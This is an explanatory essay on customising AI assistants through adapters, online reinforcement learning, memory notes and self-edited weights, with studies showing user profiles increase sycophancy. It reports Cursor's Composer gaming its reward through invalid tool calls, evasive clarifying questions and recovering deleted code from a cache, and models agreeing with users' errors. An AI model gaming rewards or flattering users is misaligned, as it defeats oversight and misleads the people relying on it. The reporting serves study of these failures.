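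Accuracy here means how often the model correctly predicts the next token of a document, as in pretraining. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with an adapter and 63.4% without one. The unmodified model scored that high because much of any text is predictable from the words before it. The adapters therefore carried a lot of each document into a very large model. But Devine and colleagues point out that names and numbers are among the hardest tokens to store, and those are what a caseworker would ask about. They haven't yet tested whether the model can answer questions.

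The adapters also worked only at lengths used in the hypernetwork's training. At 8,192 tokens, their advantage over the unmodified model shrank to between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell to between 22% and 25%, far worse than with no adapter. The charity's 50,000-token handbook would need 13 separate adapters.

Zhong and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and say they did not examine larger ones, so their results don't show how their method, CLIK, would perform on larger models. But they tested it more thoroughly. CLIK generates the adapter's parts for all layers together, so that the changes in one layer can fit those in another, whereas Doc-to-LoRA calculates each layer's part separately. To compare the two methods, they retrained Doc-to-LoRA on the same base model and data.

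| Test of Qwen3-4B | Document in context | CLIK adapter | Doc-to-LoRA adapter | No document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD score (F1, out of 100) | 71.1 | 46.3 | 29.6 | 15.1 |
| Stating an invented fact from the document | 93.8% | 72.5% | 43.2% | 0.4% |
| Following a document that contradicts a well-known fact | 84.7% | 56.1% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Accuracy on unrelated questions, relative to no document | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 100% |

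Doc-to-LoRA's F1 score of 29.6 is only 42% of the score with the document in context, which looks much worse than its earlier result. Much of the difference comes from wordy answers. F1 combines recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer, with precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer. Doc-to-LoRA's recall was 79.1, close to CLIK's 81.7, but its precision was only 20.2 because its answers included many extra words, which a caseworker might not mind.

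She would mind the errors in the second and third rows. For the second row, Zhong and colleagues made two copies of a passage that differed in a single invented name or date, and checked whether each adapter produced its own version. Even CLIK failed more than a quarter of the time. For the third, the passages contradicted something the model had learned in pretraining, for example by changing the location of a famous landmark. The model reverted to the original fact in 32.4% of cases with CLIK and 55.4% with Doc-to-LoRA, but in only 11.9% with the text in context. A local rule that departs from common practice is the sort of thing the charity most needs its assistant to get right.

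The last row is more reassuring than the result with "You are a useful assistant", because every method left general knowledge almost intact. The two experiments used different base models, training data and questions, so they don't show how much damage an adapter usually does. Neither experiment tested whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

Speed isn't a strong argument for adapters either. Software can process a document once, save the intermediate results and reuse them for each new question, which is called prefix caching. For a document of about 2,000 tokens, the model began its answer in 3.7 milliseconds with prefix caching and 3.5 with a CLIK adapter. Its average score over six tests was 50.4 with caching and 30.0 with the adapter. But the saved results took up seven times as much memory as the adapter. A company that serves thousands of customers at once might accept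 some loss of accuracy to save that memory, though the charity has no reason to.

### Many documents, and documents that change

A real archive holds many documents, and keeping a separate adapter for each soon becomes unwieldy. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious solutions fail. If software chooses one adapter for each question, a question about both the handbook and a tenant's file gets only one of the two adapters it needs. If all the adapters are joined together, the result grows with every document.

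Averaging adapters keeps the size fixed but weakens each one's contribution. Yang and colleagues found that adapters fine-tuned directly on different passages had a cosine similarity close to zero, so each changed the model in a different direction. The average of ten such adapters contains each one at about a tenth of its strength. Adapters generated by hypernetworks were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 for a similar system called SHINE.

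The researchers therefore merge the documents one step earlier, by combining the hypernetwork's intermediate results and turning them into a single adapter of the usual size. This gave better answers than merging finished adapters. They tested it on groups of two, five and ten short passages, which is far less text than ten years of case notes.

Updating an adapter is also unsolved. Zhong and colleagues tried feeding an existing adapter back into CLIK with the latest question and answer, so that the new adapter would contain both. The SQuAD score fell to 25.2, compared with 46.3 when they left the first adapter alone. They had not trained CLIK for this, and think such training might help. Rebuilding the adapter from the whole text each time worked, scoring 47.9, but requires processing all the text again after each exchange. Adding a dated line to a tenant's file when she misses a payment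 is much simpler.

### Training on live use

Cursor's method trains the model on what programmers do with its output, and needs no documents. The company first applied it to Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion they can accept with one key. By September 2025, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of evidence about which suggestions people wanted.

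Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above that threshold and show nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and the further edits it might lead to.

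The training program then has to work out how to change the weights. It uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

J is the average reward, θ the weights, s the state of the programmer's code, and a the model's action, which is either a particular suggestion or none. π is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward it earned. ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many cases. The program makes each rewarded action more probable and each penalised one less so, in proportion to the size of the reward or penalty.

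The average has to come from the current model's actions. Once the weights change, the old data come from a model no longer in use. Cursor must release the new version to collect more, which makes release a step within training. One round took Tab between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

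Composer does larger jobs than Tab, such as editing several files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training loop. Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and collects billions of tokens from people's work with it. Software converts their reactions into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could ship several versions of Composer in a day.

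Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different ones to different users. The retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. The gains are modest, but they may be enough for a company that can repeat the process every five hours.

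Training with real users also avoids the difficulty of simulating them. Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments, and Jackson and colleagues write that the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that the model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

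However, live training also led Composer to exploit a flaw in the training process. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and the training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid the penalty for failing a task by issuing an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

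The second trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor had deliberately let Tab show nothing without penalty, but hadn't intended to give Composer a similar option. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

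Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is more likely in live training but also easier to catch, because real users with work to finish will object. Their second example doesn't fit this argument well, because people often welcome a clarifying question, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring edit rates. Users can also react only to what they notice. If a programmer keeps an edit that contains a hidden security flaw, the edit counts as a success by the first of Cursor's three measures. Tests before release could catch such a flaw, but only if someone has thought to test for it, and the only test Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench.

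It isn't clear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 in May describes other training methods, including 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, and doesn't mention live use. Those tasks led to more gaming. In one case, Cursor had deleted a function for Composer to rewrite, and Composer recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. Others can still copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software for a similar loop, which a company can try first on users who have opted in.

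So far, this kind of training has changed one model for all its users rather than customising it for particular ones. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for specific organisations and types of work. These would probably suit only large customers, because the rewards are so noisy that the method needs very large batches of data. Cursor was collecting billions of tokens for each update. A few dozen caseworkers would not produce enough data, though a bank with thousands of programmers might.

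## What counts as training

On the simplest view, training changes a model's weights and reading a file doesn't. This fits how most people use the word, since they call it training when Cursor adjusts Composer's weights every five hours but not when a caseworker attaches a tenant's letter to a chat. The view works less well for an assistant that keeps notes for a year, or for software that turns a document into weights in under a second.

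### Why people keep the distinction

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defends the simple view because the distinction it draws affects what people can repair. If retrieval brings harmful text into an answer, somebody can delete the document. If a model has picked up a harmful pattern from its users, fixing it means finding and changing the right weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The Initiative compares deleting the document to fixing a reference, and editing the weights to brain surgery. The charity's manager could likewise delete a bad page of the handbook from a project, but not from the weights of a model fine-tuned on the handbook.

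### Reading as an equivalent change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that makes the line between reading and training less clear. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current token. A feedforward network then processes that vector separately from the others. A document in the context can therefore affect the feedforward network only through the attention layer's output.

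Let a be the attention layer's output for some token when the document is absent, and let δ be the difference the document makes. With the document present, the output is a + δ. If W is the first weight matrix of the feedforward network, the network calculates W(a + δ). Dherin and colleagues looked for a changed matrix, W + ΔW, that would give the same result from a alone. The answer is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

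Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ. So (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ, which is W(a + δ). The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way and produces the same output. The formula works only if a is non-zero. ΔW has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter, and is the smallest change to W that makes the two results match.

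For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so that it doubles the first number of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. Let a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). With the document, the network multiplies W by a + δ = (1, 1) and gets (2, 1). Without it, the network would multiply W by a and get (2, 0).

We can now remove the document and change the weights instead. Wδ is (0, 1) and a has length 1, so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying that matrix by a gives (2, 1), the same output as with the document. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell whether the model had been given the document or had different weights.

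### Why one change does not fit every token

Another token in the same answer has a = (0, 1) and δ = (1, 0). With the document, the network again multiplies W by (1, 1) and gets (2, 1). But adding the previous example's ΔW to W gives this token (0, 1), the same result as without the document. The minimal change affects only the part of a vector that lies along the first token's a, and this token's a is at right angles to that.

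The second token needs its own ΔW, with the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Adding the two changes happens to work for both tokens. But if a third token has a = (1, 1) and the document makes no difference to it, its correct result is (2, 1), and the combined change gives (4, 2). The single matrix with the smallest total squared error over all three tokens gives (1.33, 0.67) for the first two and (2.67, 1.33) for the third, although the correct result for all three is (2, 1).

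Dherin and colleagues calculate this kind of compromise and call it a thought patch. They find the exact change for each of a set of sample queries, then find the one fixed matrix closest to all of those changes. In a single-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the patch worked better on new queries as they raised the number of samples from 1 to 100. An adapter made by Doc-to-LoRA is also one fixed change that must work for every token, which may partly explain why it loses accuracy compared with having the text in context.

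The model also never calculates ΔW when it reads. Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the equivalent computation "is never performed on the hardware". The stored weights do not change, so there is no altered matrix to restore when the caseworker closes the chat.

The paper also describes reading as a form of gradient descent, the standard method of training, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces an error fastest. Each further token of context alters ΔW slightly, and these changes can be written as steps of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way if one is free to choose the error, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Their experiment is better evidence. They gave a transformer some examples as context, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The errors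 fell in similar ways, and the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the real ones. But the task was to fit linear functions, which is very different from advising a tenant.

### From a single block to real models

The theorem is easiest to prove for one simplified block, and two later papers extend it to designs closer to those in use. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the text and every block, including the normalisation steps that keep a standard transformer's numbers within a manageable range. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the result on a five-layer transformer, again with linear functions, but their analysis covers only one step of generation.

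*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and several other model families. Many of these designs lack the constant terms that the original proof used to absorb part of the document's effect, so the new proof adjusts other weights instead. It also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feedforward networks for each token.

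To test this, Goldwaser and colleagues asked a small Gemma 3 model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request, changed the weights to compensate, and had the model produce a token. They recalculated the weights for each later token to account for the words already written as well. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model produced the same token as the original every time. With the less precise numbers common in practice, the tokens matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

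These results show that the equivalence holds in real language models. As Goldwaser and colleagues point out, the results don't prove that a transformer carries out any such learning procedure when it processes text.

Some models store something like a weight matrix as they read. In linear attention, a kind of attention that needs less compute, the model calculates two vectors from each token, a key k and a value v. The document's contribution is the sum of the products vkᵀ, a matrix that stays the same size however long the document is and doesn't depend on the question. The Qwen3.5 models use a more elaborate form of linear attention in some of their layers, so part of what they have read is stored in a matrix that changes with every token. People call this matrix context because the software normally discards it when the conversation ends, but the software could save it and load it again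 next week.

### Changing weights without training

A model's weights can change without what most engineers would call training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems, and a Python session for editing the weights. The session blocked gradients and all the other usual training tools. The model chose new values by its own reasoning, tested itself on the same problems with and without the edit, and decided whether to submit it.

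The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least some of the gain came from finishing answers. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens, while the edited model solved it. Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

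Fan and colleagues say this involves "no gradients and no training". They use "training" to mean a procedure in which a program repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce an error or raise a reward. Under that definition, Doc-to-LoRA doesn't train the model on the charity's handbook either, since the hypernetwork produces the adapter in one go. If training means any change to the weights, both methods count as training. The simple view treats the procedure and the change in weights as the same thing, which was reasonable when the procedure was the only practical way to change the weights.

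The procedure can also run while a model is in use. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026) describes using the context as training data. This is training by either definition, but if the software discards the altered weights after the conversation, the effect lasts no longer than that of an attached file.

In another design, the same information starts in short-term memory and ends up in the weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a "sleep framework" on 27 October. While awake, the model keeps new information in fast, temporary components. During a scheduled sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into fresh weights in its long-term memory, clears the temporary components, and then trains on examples it has generated itself. When the researchers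 taught the model new languages one after another, it lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. Google hasn't said that any product works this way. If one did, a fact that a user mentioned would, under the simple view, be context until the model's next sleep and training afterwards.

### Six questions about a change

Asking whether something is training bundles together several questions that used to have the same answer. It is clearer to ask them one at a time:

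- Did any weights change?
- How long does the effect last?
- Does it reach anyone besides the user whose material caused it?
- Can a person read what changed?
- Can somebody undo it, and in particular take out one item and leave the rest?
- Who decided on the change?

The table applies these questions to six cases, ranging from a letter attached to one chat to a model that a developer trains next year on this year's conversations.

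| Case | Weights changed? | Lasts | Reaches | Readable? | Reversible? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in one chat | No | For that chat | One user | Yes | Yes | The user |
| Project file | No | Until someone deletes it | Everyone in the project | Yes | Mostly, though old chats may quote it | The owner, or members with permission |
| Memory note | No | Until someone or something deletes or replaces it | Usually one user | If the product shows it | Mostly, though other notes may repeat it | Often the software or the model |
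| Generated adapter | Extra weights added | While it is loaded | Whoever uses that assistant | No, though the source document is | As a whole, but not item by item | The builder |
| Five-hourly checkpoint | Yes | Until the next one, which builds on it | Every user of the model | No | Only by going back to an older checkpoint | The developer, guided by users' reactions |
| Next year's model trained on chats | Yes | For the life of the model, and perhaps longer | Every user of the model | No | Only by retraining or withdrawing it | The developer |

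Adding a file to one chat and training a model on people's chats get opposite answers to nearly every question. People disagree about the cases in between, where some answers fit training and others fit deployment.

Suppose a caseworker in a shared project saves one of the assistant's answers as a source, and the answer gives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. The model's weights haven't changed, but the mistake can now affect everyone's answers in the project, possibly for years, and the colleagues who rely on the saved answer never agreed to it. If software instead generates an adapter from a letter, uses it for one question and deletes it, the weights do change briefly, but nothing else about the process resembles training, and it puts a tenant at far less risk than the saved answer does.

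The number of people a change affects is a poor test by itself because it depends on how widely the change is shared. A project shared across an office can serve more people than an adapter used by one person. The test does help to separate customisation from Cursor's updates, since the charity's handbook affects only the charity, while a programmer who deletes a suggested edit helps, very slightly, to change the tool for other users.

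### Reading and repairing weights

Text seems to have the clear advantage of being readable, but only if the product lets people see it. A manager may know less about what a ChatGPT project has retained than about a fine-tuned model whose training examples she kept. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a method that is also only partly readable. A program turns a written description of a task, such as picking out the important lines in a computer's logs, into a compact set of numbers that a small model can run, and a person can check the description but not the numbers.

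Weights are also becoming a little easier to read. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports on work that Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators published on 2 November. GPT-6 Astra worked out from a model's weights that it had learned to play the video game Pong. Astra also fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing that model's weights, raising its score on a maths test sixfold. These models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could do this only because its training included earlier experiments of the same kind by people.

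Fan and colleagues tried a repair too. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, after which the copy could solve almost nothing. They then gave the undamaged model only the damaged weights and the information that some values were corrupt, and it found the matrix and wrote replacements. The repaired copy solved 33% of a set of maths problems and recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. This is impressive, but the random numbers stood out because they were spread about 200 times as widely as the normal ones. A habit of giving tenants false hope, learned gradually from thousands of conversations, would probably not be confined to eight conspicuous rows.

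How easily someone can undo a change depends heavily on whether the software stored it separately and recorded where it went. An adapter's weights can be removed completely, while a deleted document can still affect answers through old chats that quote it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is still right about learned patterns, but it draws too sharp a contrast between text and weights.

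### Who chooses the lesson

The cases also differ in who decides what shapes the assistant. A manager who uploads a handbook has chosen what the assistant should follow. With a memory note, the caseworker may only have mentioned that a tenant will pay £40 a month, and the software selected that detail to keep. Cursor's users choose which edits to accept, but Cursor chooses how to turn those choices into a reward, and no user decides what Composer learns from it.

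In some research systems, the model has considerable influence over its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, in which the model writes its own training examples and can specify the training settings. Ordinary fine-tuning on those examples then permanently changes the model's weights. This is clearly training, although the model does part of the trainer's job. An agent that writes a lasting instruction into its own notes makes a comparable choice without changing its weights.

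The word "training" is probably still best kept for procedures that adjust weights. Most engineers use it that way, and under a wider definition, attaching a letter would always count as training. But under the narrow definition, a company that promises not to train on the charity's files has answered only one of the six questions. It hasn't said how long it will keep the files or whose answers they might affect.

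### Is written memory continual learning?

Continual learning means learning that continues after release, from what the system encounters in use. Researchers disagree about whether an assistant that writes notes and reads them later already does this, partly because they define the term differently. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from its use, which excludes notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likewise concludes that today's language models aren't capable of continual learning. It argues that they have no equivalent of the human hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly for the neocortex to absorb over time.

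According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, language models have enormous memory in their weights and a lot more in their context, but no way to move information from one to the other, so a model loses whatever it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends. That is true of a model alone, but Kumari (2026), in *AI amnesia*, also counts the databases and summaries around the model as part of an assistant's memory.

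The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such systems can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that stay in its context permanently, and longer documentation that it can look up. In the post's rough calculation, a model has a context of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes, condense them and continue the work. The figures are invented, as the post says, and rather pessimistic. With 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days.

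The post then describes a case in which the time between model releases shrinks from 50 days to a day or an hour. It claims that there would then be no practical difference between passing notes from one model to the next and learning continually. But however often the developer released a new model, notes about the charity would stay in the charity's files and still take up space in the context. The contents of the new weights would depend on what the developer had trained them on.

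The essay on Patel's website argues for putting learning back into the weights, because a store of everything a model has read can't keep growing with every user and every year. People instead compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations. The essay also argues that developers waste a chance to improve their models. A developer uses perhaps 30% to 50% of its computing power to run models for users, and could learn from this use what people want and what mistakes the model makes in real work, but hardly any of it improves the model. The essay also presents the opposing view fairly. On that view, new employees are often not much use for their first six months, so an assistant that could hold six months of work in its context might not need anything more.

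Experiments could test whether notes can carry skills as well as facts, a question that underlies the argument about definitions. In the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, one reader objects that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but not how to play as well as the best humans. The author replies that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some examples, and that it would improve if it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them. The reader answers that some skills can't usefully be written down. He accepts that the intermediate results a model stores while reading are in principle big enough to hold a skill, and even calls them a kind of weights, but says nobody has a method for getting a new, deep skill into them.

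Research on whether models learn from examples in their context has produced mixed results. As Dherin and colleagues recount, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving a model examples with random labels did not make it dramatically worse at a task, which suggests that the examples mainly triggered an ability the model already had. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models begin to learn from examples whose labels have been switched. The ability to learn something new from context may well grow with model size, so conclusions drawn from 2022 models could be badly out of date.

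An assistant that reads its own notes does learn after release, in the ordinary sense that it does better in June because of something it encountered in March. Denying this because the learning is in a text file seems needlessly strict. But the objection about skills is serious. The charity can put a seven-day deadline in a note, but an experienced adviser might struggle to write down how she can tell from a tenant's muddled account on the phone that the landlord has probably served the wrong form. A fair test would give one assistant a year of notes from such calls, update another's weights from the same calls, and compare how well they did with new tenants. Neither *Prosaic Continual Learning* nor the essay on Patel's website reports such a test.

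## How documents and user profiles change an assistant's honesty and refusals

Notes about users can help an assistant give them more useful answers, but in most tests the notes have also made it more inclined to agree with them. Adding documents to the context can also lead some models to answer dangerous questions they would otherwise refuse. Ordinary notes and harmless documents can cause these effects, even when no attacker has planted instructions in them.

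### Agreeing with a familiar user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or excessive mirroring of the user's views or self-image. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether it increases as a chatbot accumulates context about a user. They had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student asked it about 90 questions, on topics ranging from coursework to budgeting.

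The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without a student's history in the context. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human graders 81.5% of the time.

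The model received the history either as the student's actual chats, which averaged 34,000 tokens, or as a memory profile summarising those chats. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with past chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
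| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

Gemini usually pointed out that the user was at fault when it had no context, but usually didn't when it had a profile of the user. Llama's results deserve less weight because it produced gibberish with many of the longer contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those. A profile doesn't make every model more agreeable, since it didn't have that effect on GPT 5.1.

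Some of the increase did not depend on the students. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama when Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated chats about facts and writing tasks.

Mirroring of political views followed a different pattern. Students rated how closely the model's explanations of ten American policy topics matched their own politics. Past chats made no significant difference to the ratings unless the model could work out the student's politics from them, in which case the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

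The researchers generated these profiles themselves with a simple method, because companies don't offer their own memory features to outside programs. ChatGPT's or Gemini's real memory could do better or worse.

### Whether the profile has to match

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), tested whether any personal text has this effect or only text about the right person. The researchers used 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and designed to invite the assistant's agreement. They labelled each user's claim for correctness in advance, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy.

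Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of other conversation separated the profile from the message, and a profile of someone else had almost no effect. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation was someone else's.

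All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The two studies' results partly conflict. Jain and colleagues used general dilemmas unrelated to any particular student, so going by Meta's result, their profiles should have had little effect. The instruction to personalise may explain the difference, and Jain and colleagues suspect that it mattered more than the facts about the student. If they are right, that helps builders, because deleting an instruction is much easier than cleaning up a year of notes.

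In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested user profiles and retrieved memories separately. The profiles listed the user's preferences and facts such as age, profession and health, while the memories were passages from past conversations. They gave each of 13 models a score out of 100 for resisting sycophancy. GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 with no personal context, 72.9 with memories and 10.3 with a profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0 with no personal context, 52.1 with memories and 1.2 with a profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, because memories lowered its score more than the profile did.

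When the researchers then reversed the preference in the profile, the model's answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the stated preference was driving the answer. The scores are harder to interpret, because the grader measured how far an answer had drifted from a general answer towards the user's preferences, and a user might welcome some of that drift.

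Suppose the assistant's notes record that a caseworker distrusts a landlord. If she asks whether his latest notice is valid, she needs the same answer as a colleague who likes him. A builder can't assume that a model will give her that answer just because it passed one such test. GPT-5.1 was steady in the students' dilemmas, but the later GPT-5.4 did badly with Wang and colleagues' profiles. None of these studies covers the GPT-6 models.

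Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if the trainer rewards the wrong behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness nonetheless rewarded validating users' views and penalised challenging them. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such rules separately and compared it with one trained on the opposite rule. In all 20 pairs, the model trained on the original rule showed more inappropriate agreement, by 2.95 points on average and by 5.98 for supportiveness. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. But supportiveness is a value that a charity could easily choose when fine-tuning a model.

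### What a note leaves out

When a memory system turns a conversation into notes, what it discards can matter more than what it keeps.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on the same subject. They measured how often the model switched to the answer the user's mistake implied, counting only questions it had answered correctly with no context.

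On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had only notes made by the memory system Mem0. With two other commercial systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The researchers blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. They varied how the assistant had responded in the original conversation. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep kept more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant criticised the belief. The biggest improvement came when the user admitted the mistake, which brought Mem0's rate down to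 6.9%.

For example, a caseworker might say in March that a landlord can change the locks once a tenant is two months behind on rent. The assistant explains that the landlord can't, and she moves on. If the stored note contains only her remark, a session in June starts with the error but not the correction.

Even a one-sentence memory can make an assistant less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a mistaken memory to factual questions, phrased as something the user might naturally have mentioned, such as learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the misleading clue rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

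In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues define memory-induced sycophancy as stored beliefs or traits influencing an answer that should be neutral and factual. This is harder for users to spot than ordinary flattery, because they may have expressed no opinion in the current conversation and may have forgotten an opinion they gave earlier.

### Personal details that crowd out the answer

Personal context can also make an answer worse without making it false. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users to test for irrelevant personal references, repeated use of the same memories, and sycophancy. Adding a memory system lowered models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

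Part of that fall was inevitable, because a model with no memories can't bring up irrelevant ones. One question asked for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages, when the user's memories were about cooking. On such questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 38.0 with a memory system called MemU.

The factual questions make a fairer comparison, because a model can accept a false claim with or without memory. On questions containing a factual error related to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81.0 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it, depending on the memory system.

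Hu and colleagues found two likely causes of the bad answers. The memory systems returned something even when nothing relevant was stored, and the models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how heavily the model weights each token. This result is consistent with the memories causing the bad answers, but doesn't prove that they did.

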